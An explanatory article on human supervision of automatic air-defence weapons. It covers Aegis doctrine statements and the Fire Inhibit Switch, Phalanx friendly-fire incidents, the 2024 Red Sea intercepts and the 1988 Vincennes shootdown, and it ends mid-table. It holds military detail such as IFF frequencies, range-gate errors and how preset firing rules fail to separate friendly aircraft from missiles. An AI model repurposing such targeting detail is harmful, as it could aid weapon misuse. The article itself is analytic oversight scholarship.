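# Human supervision of weapons that fire automatically: the record of Aegis, Patriot and other air defences

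## What it means to supervise a weapon that can fire on its own

Under human-on-the-loop control, a weapon finds and fires on targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces use it mostly for air defence: on warships against anti-ship missiles, at bases against rockets and mortar shells, and in land-based missile batteries such as the American Patriot. It is a compromise between having a person approve every shot, which can be too slow to stop an incoming missile, and full automation, which leaves nobody to notice a mistake. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with such a defence in service or in development.

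The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which can fire on its own, since 1980. Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner after the ship's captain decided to fire, with no automatic firing involved. People who study these weapons disagree over whether having a few seconds to veto a shot amounts to control. Much depends on what the crew can see, how long they have to decide, and what the weapon does if they do nothing.

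### In, on and out of the loop

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sorts weapons by a person's power to intervene in the loop, the cycle of observing, judging and acting that ends in a shot. With a human in the loop, the machine performs its task and then waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless the operator halts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and step in while it works. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one, is a rare weapon of this kind. Whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

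Other writers use different names for the same distinction. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of army air defences, uses "supervisory control" for a human on the loop. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) contrasts "management by consent" with "management by exception".

These labels describe a weapon's setting rather than its hardware. A sailor normally controls Phalanx directly, but as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode if more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. Patriot likewise has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, which use the same radar, computer and launcher. In automatic mode, Patriot can fire if the crew does nothing, whereas in semi-automatic mode the crew must act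 before it fires.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, draw the line elsewhere. Adapting a five-step scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they count a person who approves a target picked by the program as on the loop, because that person only reacts to the machine's choice. They argue that at machine speed the approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. They are right that a hurried approval may involve little thought, but a weapon that fires only if someone presses a button still differs from one that fires unless someone does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, would drop the loop vocabulary because he thinks it suggests continuous human oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles lack. He prefers to speak of human judgement in authorising force.

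### One engagement from first echo to impact

The main parts of an air defence are radars, a command module that processes their data, launchers, and the interceptors (missiles or shells) that destroy the target. An engagement begins when a radar picks up an echo. The computer opens a track, its running record of one object's position, speed and altitude. The next step is classification, which means working out whether the object is, for example, an airliner, a fighter, a missile or a flock of birds. Identification is a separate step that establishes whose aircraft it is. The system can compare the track with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and some systems also send the aircraft a coded radio question.

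Meanwhile, the crew can add information the radar cannot supply, such as a warning from another unit or a report of a friendly pilot in trouble. They also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that say when they may use force. If there are several threats, the command module ranks them by criteria that people programmed in advance. The decision to fire comes next, and on Patriot the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

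| Step | What the system does | Person's part in semi-automatic mode | Person's part in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Picks up an echo and follows it | Watches the display | Watches the display |
| Classify | Labels the kind of object | Can question the label before approving a shot | Can question the label, but must do so before launch |
| Identify | Checks flight paths and the radio reply | Adds outside information and applies the rules of engagement | Can do the same, while the engagement proceeds |
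| Decide | Ranks threats and selects a target | Must authorise the shot | Must halt the shot to prevent it |
| Launch | Fires the interceptor | Has already approved it | Has let it pass |
| Flight | Steers the interceptor to the target | Can abort, on some systems | Can abort, on some systems |

In both modes, a person has something to do at nearly every step. But in automatic mode the crew has limited time to act, and doubts have no effect unless someone turns them into an order. Hawley adds that Patriot's automatic mode has few points at which operators can influence an engagement without stopping it.

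The steps matter because a mistake can be made or corrected at any of them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, found that very few incidents resulted from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all of them, people had fired on purpose, but at the wrong target. Its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* treats the error as a chain that correct information can break at any link.

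### Identification friend or foe

The coded radio question is called IFF, for identification friend or foe. It was developed because early radar showed that something was there but not what it was. In 1937 the British ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off, so that the radar echo pulsed in a pattern the operator could recognise. Modern systems use a transponder, a radio that replies when it receives the right question. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the 1993 study, says that both civilian and military sets receive the question at 1.03 gigahertz and reply at 1.09. Military sets add encryption so that an enemy cannot easily imitate a friend.

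A valid encrypted reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of anything. The aircraft may be hostile, a friend with a broken transponder, an ally without compatible equipment, or an airliner, which can answer the civilian question but not the encrypted one. Asia Times reported that pilots also switch their transponders off on purpose because a reply can give away their position. The newer Mode 5 standard has the same limit. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, a summary by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), its purpose is to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder and are in line of sight.

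An aircraft whose transponder does not answer may well be friendly. Suppose, for example, that 100 aircraft are in the area, 95 friendly and 5 hostile, and that one friendly transponder in twenty fails to answer. About five friendly aircraft will be silent, along with all five hostile ones. A crew that fires on every silent track will then be wrong about half the time, even though the equipment works 95 per cent of the time. The error rate rises as the proportion of friendly aircraft increases.

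A crew needs some positive sign to show that an aircraft is hostile, such as an enemy radar signal coming from it. Another sign is the small frequency shift that spinning engine blades cause in a radar echo, which differs from engine to engine. But this identifies only the engine, and different aircraft can use the same engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can. Nationality is even harder to determine when both sides buy aircraft from the same factories. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France both had French-made aircraft.

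### The time budget

How long a crew has for all this is mostly a matter of geometry. A rough estimate is:

window = (detection range − last useful firing range) / closing speed − machine delay − crew delay

The last useful firing range is the target's distance at the last moment an interceptor can launch and still meet it in time. The delays cover the steps required whatever anyone decides: the computer must establish and display the track, an order must reach the right console, and the launcher must respond. The remaining time is available for thinking.

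If a radar detects a missile at 30 km and the last useful shot is at 6 km, the missile has 24 km to cover before it is too late to fire. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, that takes 80 seconds. A combined delay of 15 seconds leaves the crew about 65 seconds to think. At 900 metres per second, the missile covers the distance in just under 27 seconds, which leaves the crew about 12. Tripling the speed cuts the thinking time by more than four fifths because the delay stays the same. At 1,600 metres per second, the missile covers the distance in 15 seconds, so the delay leaves the crew no time to think.

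If four of the faster missiles arrive together and one officer has to judge each in turn, the officer has three seconds for each instead of 12. A radar that detected the same missile at 60 km would lengthen the window from 12 seconds to 45, but a missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is close. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports a related pattern from air-defence training, where identification errors were most frequent among crews of the shortest-range weapons. One such weapon, the Vulcan gun, cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead.

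The formula gives the time a crew in semi-automatic mode has to approve an engagement, but only the maximum time a supervisor in automatic mode has to veto one. The veto window runs from when a person can see what the machine is about to do until the last moment when it can still be stopped. A system that launches as soon as a track meets its conditions may close that window long before the geometry requires it. The option to abort in flight adds back some seconds.

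### Two errors, and what happens if nobody acts

An air-defence crew can make a mistake by shooting down a harmless aircraft or by failing to shoot an attacker. Measures that reduce one risk tend to increase the other, so armed forces weigh the consequences of both when they set their rules.

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, A the loss if the crew spares an attacker, and B the loss if it destroys an innocent aircraft. Firing has the lower expected loss when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p exceeds B / (A + B). This threshold is 10 per cent if sparing an attacker would be nine times as bad as destroying an innocent aircraft, and 50 per cent if the two would be equally bad.

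Actual rules follow this logic without using the algebra. *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts the defence of an aircraft carrier with the defence of a large area. A single attacker that gets through can cripple the carrier, so during hostilities the US Navy treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could prove otherwise. On a wide front with several layers of defence, an intruder missed by one layer meets the next, so the defenders assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had evidence against it. Fear also changes the threshold. In exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to.

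Rules for identifying hostile aircraft guide a crew that is making a decision. The firing mode determines what happens when the crew makes none because it is confused, distracted or too slow. If the weapon needs approval to fire, a crew that does nothing spares a lost airliner but also lets through a missile aimed at the ship. If the weapon fires unless someone stops it, the same inaction destroys both. Neither setting is safe in itself, so a commander who chooses between them is choosing which mistake inaction will cause. If the rules also presume that a silent aircraft is hostile and the weapon is in automatic mode, a friendly pilot with a dead transponder depends on someone on the ground noticing and acting in time.

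### The case for a supervisor

The basic reason for letting a weapon fire on its own, according to Scharre and Horowitz, is that some attacks leave people too little time to approve each engagement and still defend themselves. Hawley has become much more pessimistic about automation over his career, but he still accepts it for a saturation attack, in which there are more incoming missiles than operators could handle one by one. In that situation, he warns against supervisors who distrust the machine so much that they hold it back. If every shot required approval, such attacks would sometimes sink a ship.

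Full automation would solve the problem of speed, but it would remove the human supervisor, who is the last check on the weapon. Scharre worries mainly that a machine may keep repeating an error, and less that it errs more often than people do. A faulty weapon that nobody could stop might keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, and other weapons with the same software could fail in the same way at the same time. A supervisor can limit the damage by stopping the weapon, and on a ship or at a base is close enough to the equipment to shut it down physically if the software stops responding.

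The value of human supervision depends on how fast events unfold. Scharre compares it to supervising a self-driving car. A brake pedal is useful to an attentive person in a slow car, but being able to grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic gives only an illusion of control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group ARI, similarly argues that a weapon's operator can become a rubber stamp without at least a few seconds to think. It therefore recommends human authorisation as the normal setting, with exclusions for time-critical defences. This leaves open the hardest case, the systems that give operators the least time.

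The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* proposes that the supervisor watch for signs that the whole system is drifting or failing, rather than second-guess each target under fire. This is a more realistic task for a person with 12 seconds. The paper also concedes, as Scharre and Horowitz had before it, that the supervisor may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement and can only stop the ones after it. That is valuable protection against a runaway gun, but it does not help the first aircraft fired on by mistake.

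## Aegis and Phalanx: deciding in advance what a ship may shoot automatically

A crew that will have only seconds to judge an incoming missile can make some of the decisions weeks earlier. On American warships with the Aegis combat system, the captain decides beforehand which kinds of track the ship may fire on without further approval. Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and weapons, and it first went to sea in 1983 aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. NAVSEA, the navy command that equips the fleet, describes the system's core as automation that reduces dependence on operators. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can follow more than 100 targets at once. Captains keep automatic firing switched off until they expect a fight.

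### From manual fire to Auto-Special

For *Army of None* (2018), Scharre visited the centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the navy trains Aegis crews. He describes four Aegis settings. In Manual, sailors direct each engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, the calculations needed to hit the target, and a person decides whether to shoot. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. In that setting, the ship fires at any track that meets the captain's conditions.

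A captain can choose different settings for different threats, such as requiring approval for shots at aircraft while allowing Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. Operators load these rules into a computer, and the navy calls them doctrine statements, though elsewhere in the armed forces "doctrine" means general teaching on how to fight. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a navy training text, operators also use doctrine statements to manage the radar, so many of the statements have nothing to do with opening fire.

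Each statement has an "if" part and a "then" part. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving navy commander, the "if" part can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, and to how close it will pass to the ship. It can also refer to the track's category (air, surface or underwater), the identity the system has assigned to it, and its IFF reply.

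A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons the ship expects to meet. The captain approves the statements, and only the captain may activate them, unless written orders delegate that power to the tactical action officer, who runs the combat information centre during a watch. Leaving the decision to the captain gives it to someone with long experience. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre when Scharre visited, had served for 18 years and on three other Aegis ships before he took command of one.

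Crews group the statements into two kinds of packages, one for when there is time to examine each threat and the other for a saturation attack. A single button can activate everything in a saturation-attack package. Galluch told Scharre that he wants a person to decide as often as possible, and that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But the watch is only ten or twelve people. If they are also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats, they can miss a cruise missile coming from another direction.

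### One statement, two tracks

Real statements, with the thresholds that ships actually use, are not public. An invented one for a destroyer off a hostile coast might read as follows:

*If an object is in the air, within 25 km, on a bearing between 030 and 120 degrees, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, on course to pass within 2 km of the ship, and gives no friendly IFF reply, engage it without waiting for approval.*

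Two tracks then appear on different days. One is an anti-ship missile. The other is a friendly jet with a broken transponder, flying low and fast from an attack on the coast back to its carrier, which is beyond the destroyer.

| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km | 24 km | 24 km |
| Bearing 030 to 120 degrees | 075 degrees | 080 degrees |
| Below 100 m | 10 m | 60 m |
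| Faster than 250 m/s | 290 m/s | 260 m/s |
| Will pass within 2 km | Straight at the ship | 1 km away |
| No friendly IFF reply | No reply | No reply |
| Result in Auto-Special | Ship fires, correctly | Ship fires, wrongly |

Nothing on the destroyer malfunctions in either case. The computer applies the captain's rule exactly, but the rule does not separate the jet from the missile. Its conditions describe how a hostile missile usually flies, not whether an aircraft is hostile, and a friendly aircraft can occasionally fly the same way.

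The captain could lower the altitude limit to 30 metres. The system would then not fire on the jet, but it would also ignore a missile flying at 50 metres or one diving on the ship from high up. Leaving a gap in the bearings for returning aircraft would also help, but only until an enemy found it. The captain must still trade one error against the other, but presetting allows that decision to be made in advance, when there are officers to consult and no missile is in the air.

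Statements can also overlap. A ship might have one statement that requires approval for aircraft and another that permits automatic fire at anything low, fast and inbound, and the returning jet could satisfy both. Galluch said that his crews test how their statements overlap before relying on them. Montgomery interviewed people who had operated Aegis and still found some distrust of automatic fire, partly because operators did not understand well how the statements interact inside the computer. They also worried about the radar, because a turbulent atmosphere or a cluttered coastline can make it show objects that do not exist or miss real ones. How often this happens is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the operators are too cautious.

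### The key and the abort button

On an Aegis ship, weapons can fire under an activated statement only if someone has also turned the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is out, or is in but the light is red, no voltage can reach the launchers, whatever command the computer sends. Turning the key changes the light to green and enables the weapons. The switch is separate from the software, so it still works if a statement is badly written.

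It also lets the crew test its statements safely. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew activates them with the weapons disabled and checks whether any ordinary traffic, such as a fishing boat's helicopter or a scheduled flight, would have met the conditions for firing.

Scharre watched a crew in the simulator go through each setting. The navy let him describe what happened but not record the exact words of the commands. In manual, the crew fired well under a minute after the track appeared, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. For Auto-Special, the crew activated the statement but left the key at red. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned, and the missiles launched within a few seconds. The tactical action officer immediately turned the key back.

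Montgomery concludes that this deliberate break puts the human back in the loop, which is fair for the demonstration, where the crew could see the only target before anyone turned the key. But the key enables the weapons and does not approve a particular shot, so while it is green the system will also fire at a second track that meets the conditions. In a large attack, turning the key for each target would bring back the delay that Auto-Special exists to avoid, so the crew would have to leave it green and would then be fully on the loop.

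They could also destroy a missile after launch. In the last demonstration, Galluch let the computer fire and then ordered the crew to abort, and the simulated missile disappeared a few seconds later. For a rough estimate of how much time this adds in the friendly jet example, suppose the ship fires five seconds after the jet meets the conditions, and the interceptor averages 800 metres per second. The jet is then 22.7 km away, and the two close at 1,060 metres per second, so they meet after about 21 seconds. After subtracting a few seconds for the abort to take effect, the crew has about three times as long to correct the mistake after launch as before it. But someone must still be questioning the target at that point, and a crew in a large attack will probably have moved on to the next one.

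Keeping the weapons disabled is also risky. Montgomery opens with an invented Chinese attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The key is off, and the system needs an operator's permission to engage. By the time the crew sounds the general alarm, missiles flying at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away, and the ship is lost. The story was written to argue for more trust in automation, but the risk it describes is real. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months in the Gulf with no statements active, provided he had them tested and ready. Activating them takes only seconds, but the crew needs some warning to do it in time.

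### Phalanx, the last few seconds

The Phalanx gun shoots at missiles that get past a ship's other defences. It carries its own radar, fires 20-millimetre shells at up to 4,500 a minute, and is effective out to about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds.

The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training manual, describes two main modes for the Phalanx gun. In manual, the gun identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires it. In automatic, its program picks the target, opens fire and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. An operator at a panel in the combat information centre can override it, but there may be little time to do so. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that the gun can be set to fire two seconds after it detects a target. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds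 to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites studies in which drivers taking back control from automated cars needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation. Air defence is a different task, but a sailor who first learns of a target when the gun detects it is unlikely to be faster. In practice, the crew controls the gun by deciding when to switch automatic mode on and off.

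On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx hit a friendly battleship with no human involvement beyond that decision. Three American warships and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester were shelling Iraqi-held Faylakah Island when Iraqi forces on the shore fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which Gloucester shot down. The battleship USS Missouri had meanwhile released chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw missiles away. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away and in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the battleship. Most bounced off, but one went through thin metal and a guest cabin, and nobody was hurt.

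The report calls this a malfunction but gives no cause. The evidence does not show whether a part failed or the chaff met the gun's conditions for a threat. In the second case, the gun worked as designed and the design was at fault. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* adds that Missouri's own four Phalanx guns were also in automatic and did not fire, and that the Silkworm was outside the range of Jarrett's gun. So the only Phalanx that fired could not have stopped the missile, and its rounds hit the ship it was there to support. Jarrett's crew could have prevented this by keeping the gun in manual, but few crews would have done so with a missile in the air and no way of knowing whether another would follow.

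The other well-known Phalanx accident is often a poor example in arguments about automatic fire. In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was supposed to shoot at a target towed by an American A-6 attack plane, but shot down the plane instead. Both aviators ejected, and the ship picked them up. At first a Japanese official suspected a mechanical fault, and defence officials in Tokyo said the gun should have been programmed so that it could not hit the aircraft. Four months later, The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japan's Defense Agency had found that the gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to catch the mistake.

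A person therefore started the engagement, although the gun did the aiming. The newspaper's summary does not give the gun's mode or explain why the supposed programming did not protect the plane. The length of the tow cable is also disputed: The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the American figure as about 2.5 miles and a Japanese official's as 100 metres. The plane was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second, so the target would have been some 23 seconds behind it on the longer cable and little more than half a second behind on the shorter one. Twenty-three seconds would have been ample time to tell them apart, but with the shorter cable the officer's order would have needed almost perfect timing.

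### The Red Sea, January 2024

A ship used its Phalanx against a real anti-ship missile on 30 January 2024. Late that evening, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. The statement by CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, does not name the weapon the ship used, but CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, citing four officials, reported that it was the Phalanx, used for the first time since American ships began intercepting Houthi missiles in late 2023. A senior defence official confirmed this in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

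Earlier intercepts were at eight miles or more. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the likely speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km an hour. At that speed a missile would reach the ship from eight miles away in about 42 seconds, and from a nautical mile away in six. The official would not explain why Gravely's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile sooner. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, suggested to Navy Times that it may have flown so low that the radar detected it late. The ship may also have fired other weapons and missed.

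The gun destroyed the missile, but none of these accounts specifies its firing mode. Gravely's crew may have switched it to automatic and watched, or a sailor may have fired on the gun's recommendation. With six seconds left, the crew could have done either only if they had prepared beforehand. The engagement is not a proven success for automatic fire, but it shows why navies want the option.

Even less is known about the intercepts at longer range. At the time, the navy and CENTCOM had confirmed only one of the weapons destroyers were using against Houthi attacks, the SM-2 missile. On the night after Gravely's close call, the destroyer USS Carney shot down a ballistic missile and three drones. CENTCOM's account, as Navy Times reported it, does not include the firing mode either. Aegis ships were fighting almost daily that winter, but the public cannot tell how many of their shots, if any,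 were fired in Auto-Special.

### What a captain can foresee

Galluch argued that even in Auto-Special there is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", because the captain has made it in advance. Michael Carey takes a similar view in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), using Aegis as an example. He argues that choosing the program is a human judgement, which people can make deliberately, on the record and at their own pace. He accepts that this works best for a slow, mostly defensive warship with many people to each machine. A single program may be wrong within minutes for a drone that crosses a village and then an empty field.

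A ship's surroundings can change almost as fast, even if the ship hardly moves. For an escort, it is ordinary for the sky to be empty when the captain activates a statement and to hold a dozen friendly jets an hour later, on their way back to the carrier. In December 2024, during carrier operations in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two American Super Hornets, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

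A captain can foresee a class of objects well. Intelligence officers know roughly how fast and how low a particular missile flies and where its launchers are, and tests with the weapons disabled show which harmless local traffic looks similar. Individual exceptions, such as a transponder that fails on the way home or a cloud of chaff beside a friendly ship, are much harder to foresee. A description of a track may also leave out the most important fact. Missouri was in danger because it was near the gun's target, which no description of the target's speed or altitude would have included.

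*Army of None* points out that a crew that tests its statements on arrival learns how they behave in peacetime traffic, but will need them most in battle, when aircraft fly in unusual ways and an enemy may be trying to confuse the system. Scharre also cites the navy's safety record with Aegis as evidence that careful crews can manage a dangerous system, noting in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes shootdown had happened in almost 30 years. The crews are careful, but if captains normally sail with no statement active, most of those years provide little evidence of how safe automatic fire is when it is switched on.

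Bode and Watts want control at the moment of use, and would not accept a decision made beforehand as sufficient. They require operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. Montgomery's interviews suggest that some Aegis crews would struggle with the first requirement even in calm conditions. Hardly any crew could meet the third for every target in a saturation attack.

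Presetting lets a captain control what kinds of object the ship will attack, provided the captain understands how the statements work together. But it cannot establish whether an approaching object is really a missile. If it isn't, someone has to notice while the key or the abort button can still stop the attack, and with Phalanx there may be no time to do so.

But a rule written calmly can also be better than a decision made under fire. When the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988, they were in a gun battle with small boats and had more information than they could absorb. The airliner was on a commercial route with its transponder replying, and Scharre argues that a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired on it. Even the crude statement invented above would have excluded the airliner, because it was flying far higher than 100 metres.

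## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had about seven minutes between detecting the plane and launching two missiles at it, much longer than a ship usually gets against a low-flying missile. The ship's computers taped radar measurements and most of the crew's button presses. An inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those tapes with the crew's testimony in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes and the testimony differ on the plane's IFF reply and on whether it was climbing or diving.

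### A gun battle under a flight path

American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the rules of engagement were revised to emphasize that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988, Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military aircraft. Intelligence officers warned the ships of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

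At about 06:15 Greenwich time on 3 July, Vincennes's helicopter reported gunfire from Iranian small boats. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43, with their superiors' permission. The airliner took off four minutes later.

Captain William Rogers directed the fight from the combat information centre. He thought the boats were the most immediate threat and kept his own display on them, so he relied on his air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer beside him, for the air picture. A less experienced officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator, worked the console that assigned missiles to targets. An identification supervisor handled IFF, and a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, passed track data to the others over the ship's internal voice network.

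### From take-off to launch

The radar picked up the plane at 06:47 on 3 July, at 900 feet over the runway and 47 nautical miles away. Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which airliners use and military aircraft can also use. As the plane crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone had looked at how it was flying. The operator was following a standing order that applied to every track from Iran. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, later said he would correct that order.

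Several people remembered hearing a report of an F-14 on the voice network at around this time. They thought it came from the compartment where specialists listened for enemy signals, but the specialist there denied making the report.

At 06:48, the identification supervisor checked the airline timetable but failed to match the track to a flight. Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the navy's history office, also blames the darkness of the room and a difference in time zones for the failure. Meanwhile, the ship's crew challenged an Iranian P-3 patrol plane 64 miles to the west. The plane's crew answered that they were on a search mission and would keep away, but the Americans still suspected that the P-3 might be guiding an attacker towards them.

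The crew first warned Flight 655 by radio at 06:49 on the military distress frequency, and at 06:50 began calling on the civilian one as well. In the same minute, the identification supervisor announced a reply with the code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens. The plane was then 34 miles away and climbing through about 6,200 feet.

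At 06:50, a round jammed in the ship's forward gun. The tactical action officer put the rudder hard over at 30 knots so the rear gun could fire on the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre as the ship turned.

At 06:51, the adviser told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live data link for checking the identification. Around this time, an officer on Vincennes jumped up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

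The plane reached 20 miles at 06:52, and Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Instead, he ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar at it. A fighter pilot might have reacted to the beam, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it. The adviser then thought he saw the aircraft veer towards Montgomery. If the tapes are right, the aircraft cannot have been reacting to the beam, because the console rejected the request for a fire-control radar and did not assign one until 06:54.

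At 06:53, the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles from Vincennes, gave the last warning on the civilian frequency. The airliner was about 15 miles from Vincennes and above 11,000 feet. Shortly after 06:53:45, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Rogers decided during the last half of that minute to fire, and turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds later, when the plane was 10 miles away. It hit at 06:54:43 at 13,500 feet, while the airliner was still inside its airway and climbing towards its assigned 14,000 feet.

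### Nine warnings and no reply

Fogarty counts five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civilian one, including the last from Sides. Cox counts seven on the military frequency and three on the civilian one, and adds that nobody called on the air traffic control frequencies, which the pilot was certainly using. Three of the military warnings were addressed to an Iranian fighter or F-14, so an airliner's pilot who somehow heard them would have had no reason to think they were for him.

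The civilian warnings were little better. They were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave figures such as its course and speed, so every pilot in the crowded sky had to work out whose plane was meant. Vincennes could have identified the plane much more clearly by its transponder code, 6760, which the ship had and the control tower had assigned before take-off. Fogarty recommended that ships read out transponder codes in future warnings. He also thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres.

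Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight nearly collided with another airliner after turning as the frigate USS Halyburton had instructed.

The crew's recent experience made an unanswered challenge seem stronger evidence of an attack than it was. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor who had listened to them would expect the next aircraft to be military too. But those figures reflect which aircraft the ships chose to challenge. More than a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the region, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown. If an aircraft picked at random from that traffic didn't reply, that was weak evidence of an attack.

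### The military code

Flight 655 never sent a Mode II reply. Airbus had not fitted it with a military transponder, and the tapes contain only the civilian code for its track. The most likely source of the Mode II code 1100 is a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

The identification supervisor had two ways to see IFF replies. The main Aegis computer interrogated aircraft automatically and matched each reply to a track, and the result appeared on the operator's console. The supervisor could also interrogate an aircraft manually with a separate unit, the remote control indicator. This unit used a range gate, a setting that accepts replies only from a chosen distance. The unit can determine distance from a reply's arrival time because a radio signal takes about 12 microseconds to travel one nautical mile and back.

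The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway, which set the gate at about 47 miles. The symbol on the screen then moved with the plane, but an operator had to move the gate by hand, and the supervisor left it where it was for almost 90 seconds. By the time the airliner was 40 miles away, its replies were arriving roughly 85 microseconds too early for the gate, and the unit was still set to receive replies from the airfield.

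A parked aircraft's signal would normally be hard to pick up at that distance, but that morning a layer of air close to the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them unusually far, an effect called ducting. A transponder on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the ship's interrogation signal, and the supervisor would have attributed the reply to the plane he had selected. Fogarty lists an F-14, an F-4 and a C-130 transport as possible sources. Crist called the explanation plausible but said nobody could verify where the signal came from.

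The inquiry also considered a C-130 that took off from Bandar Abbas and was sending code 11 in Mode I, which an operator might misread as 1100 in Mode II. But the ship did not detect that plane until around the time of the launch, so it cannot have caused an identification made at 06:50. At most, it could have confused people's memories later.

After hearing the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator interrogated the track once more and received only a Mode III reply. This was only a weak reason to doubt the label, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes. Nobody removed the F-14 tag, so an identification based on a single reply stayed on the wall display, where everyone in the room could see it.

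### The descent that never happened

The ship's radar and the airliner's own altitude reports both show that the airliner climbed from takeoff until it was hit, but crew members on the Vincennes remembered it descending.

| Distance from ship | Recorded altitude | What crew members remembered |
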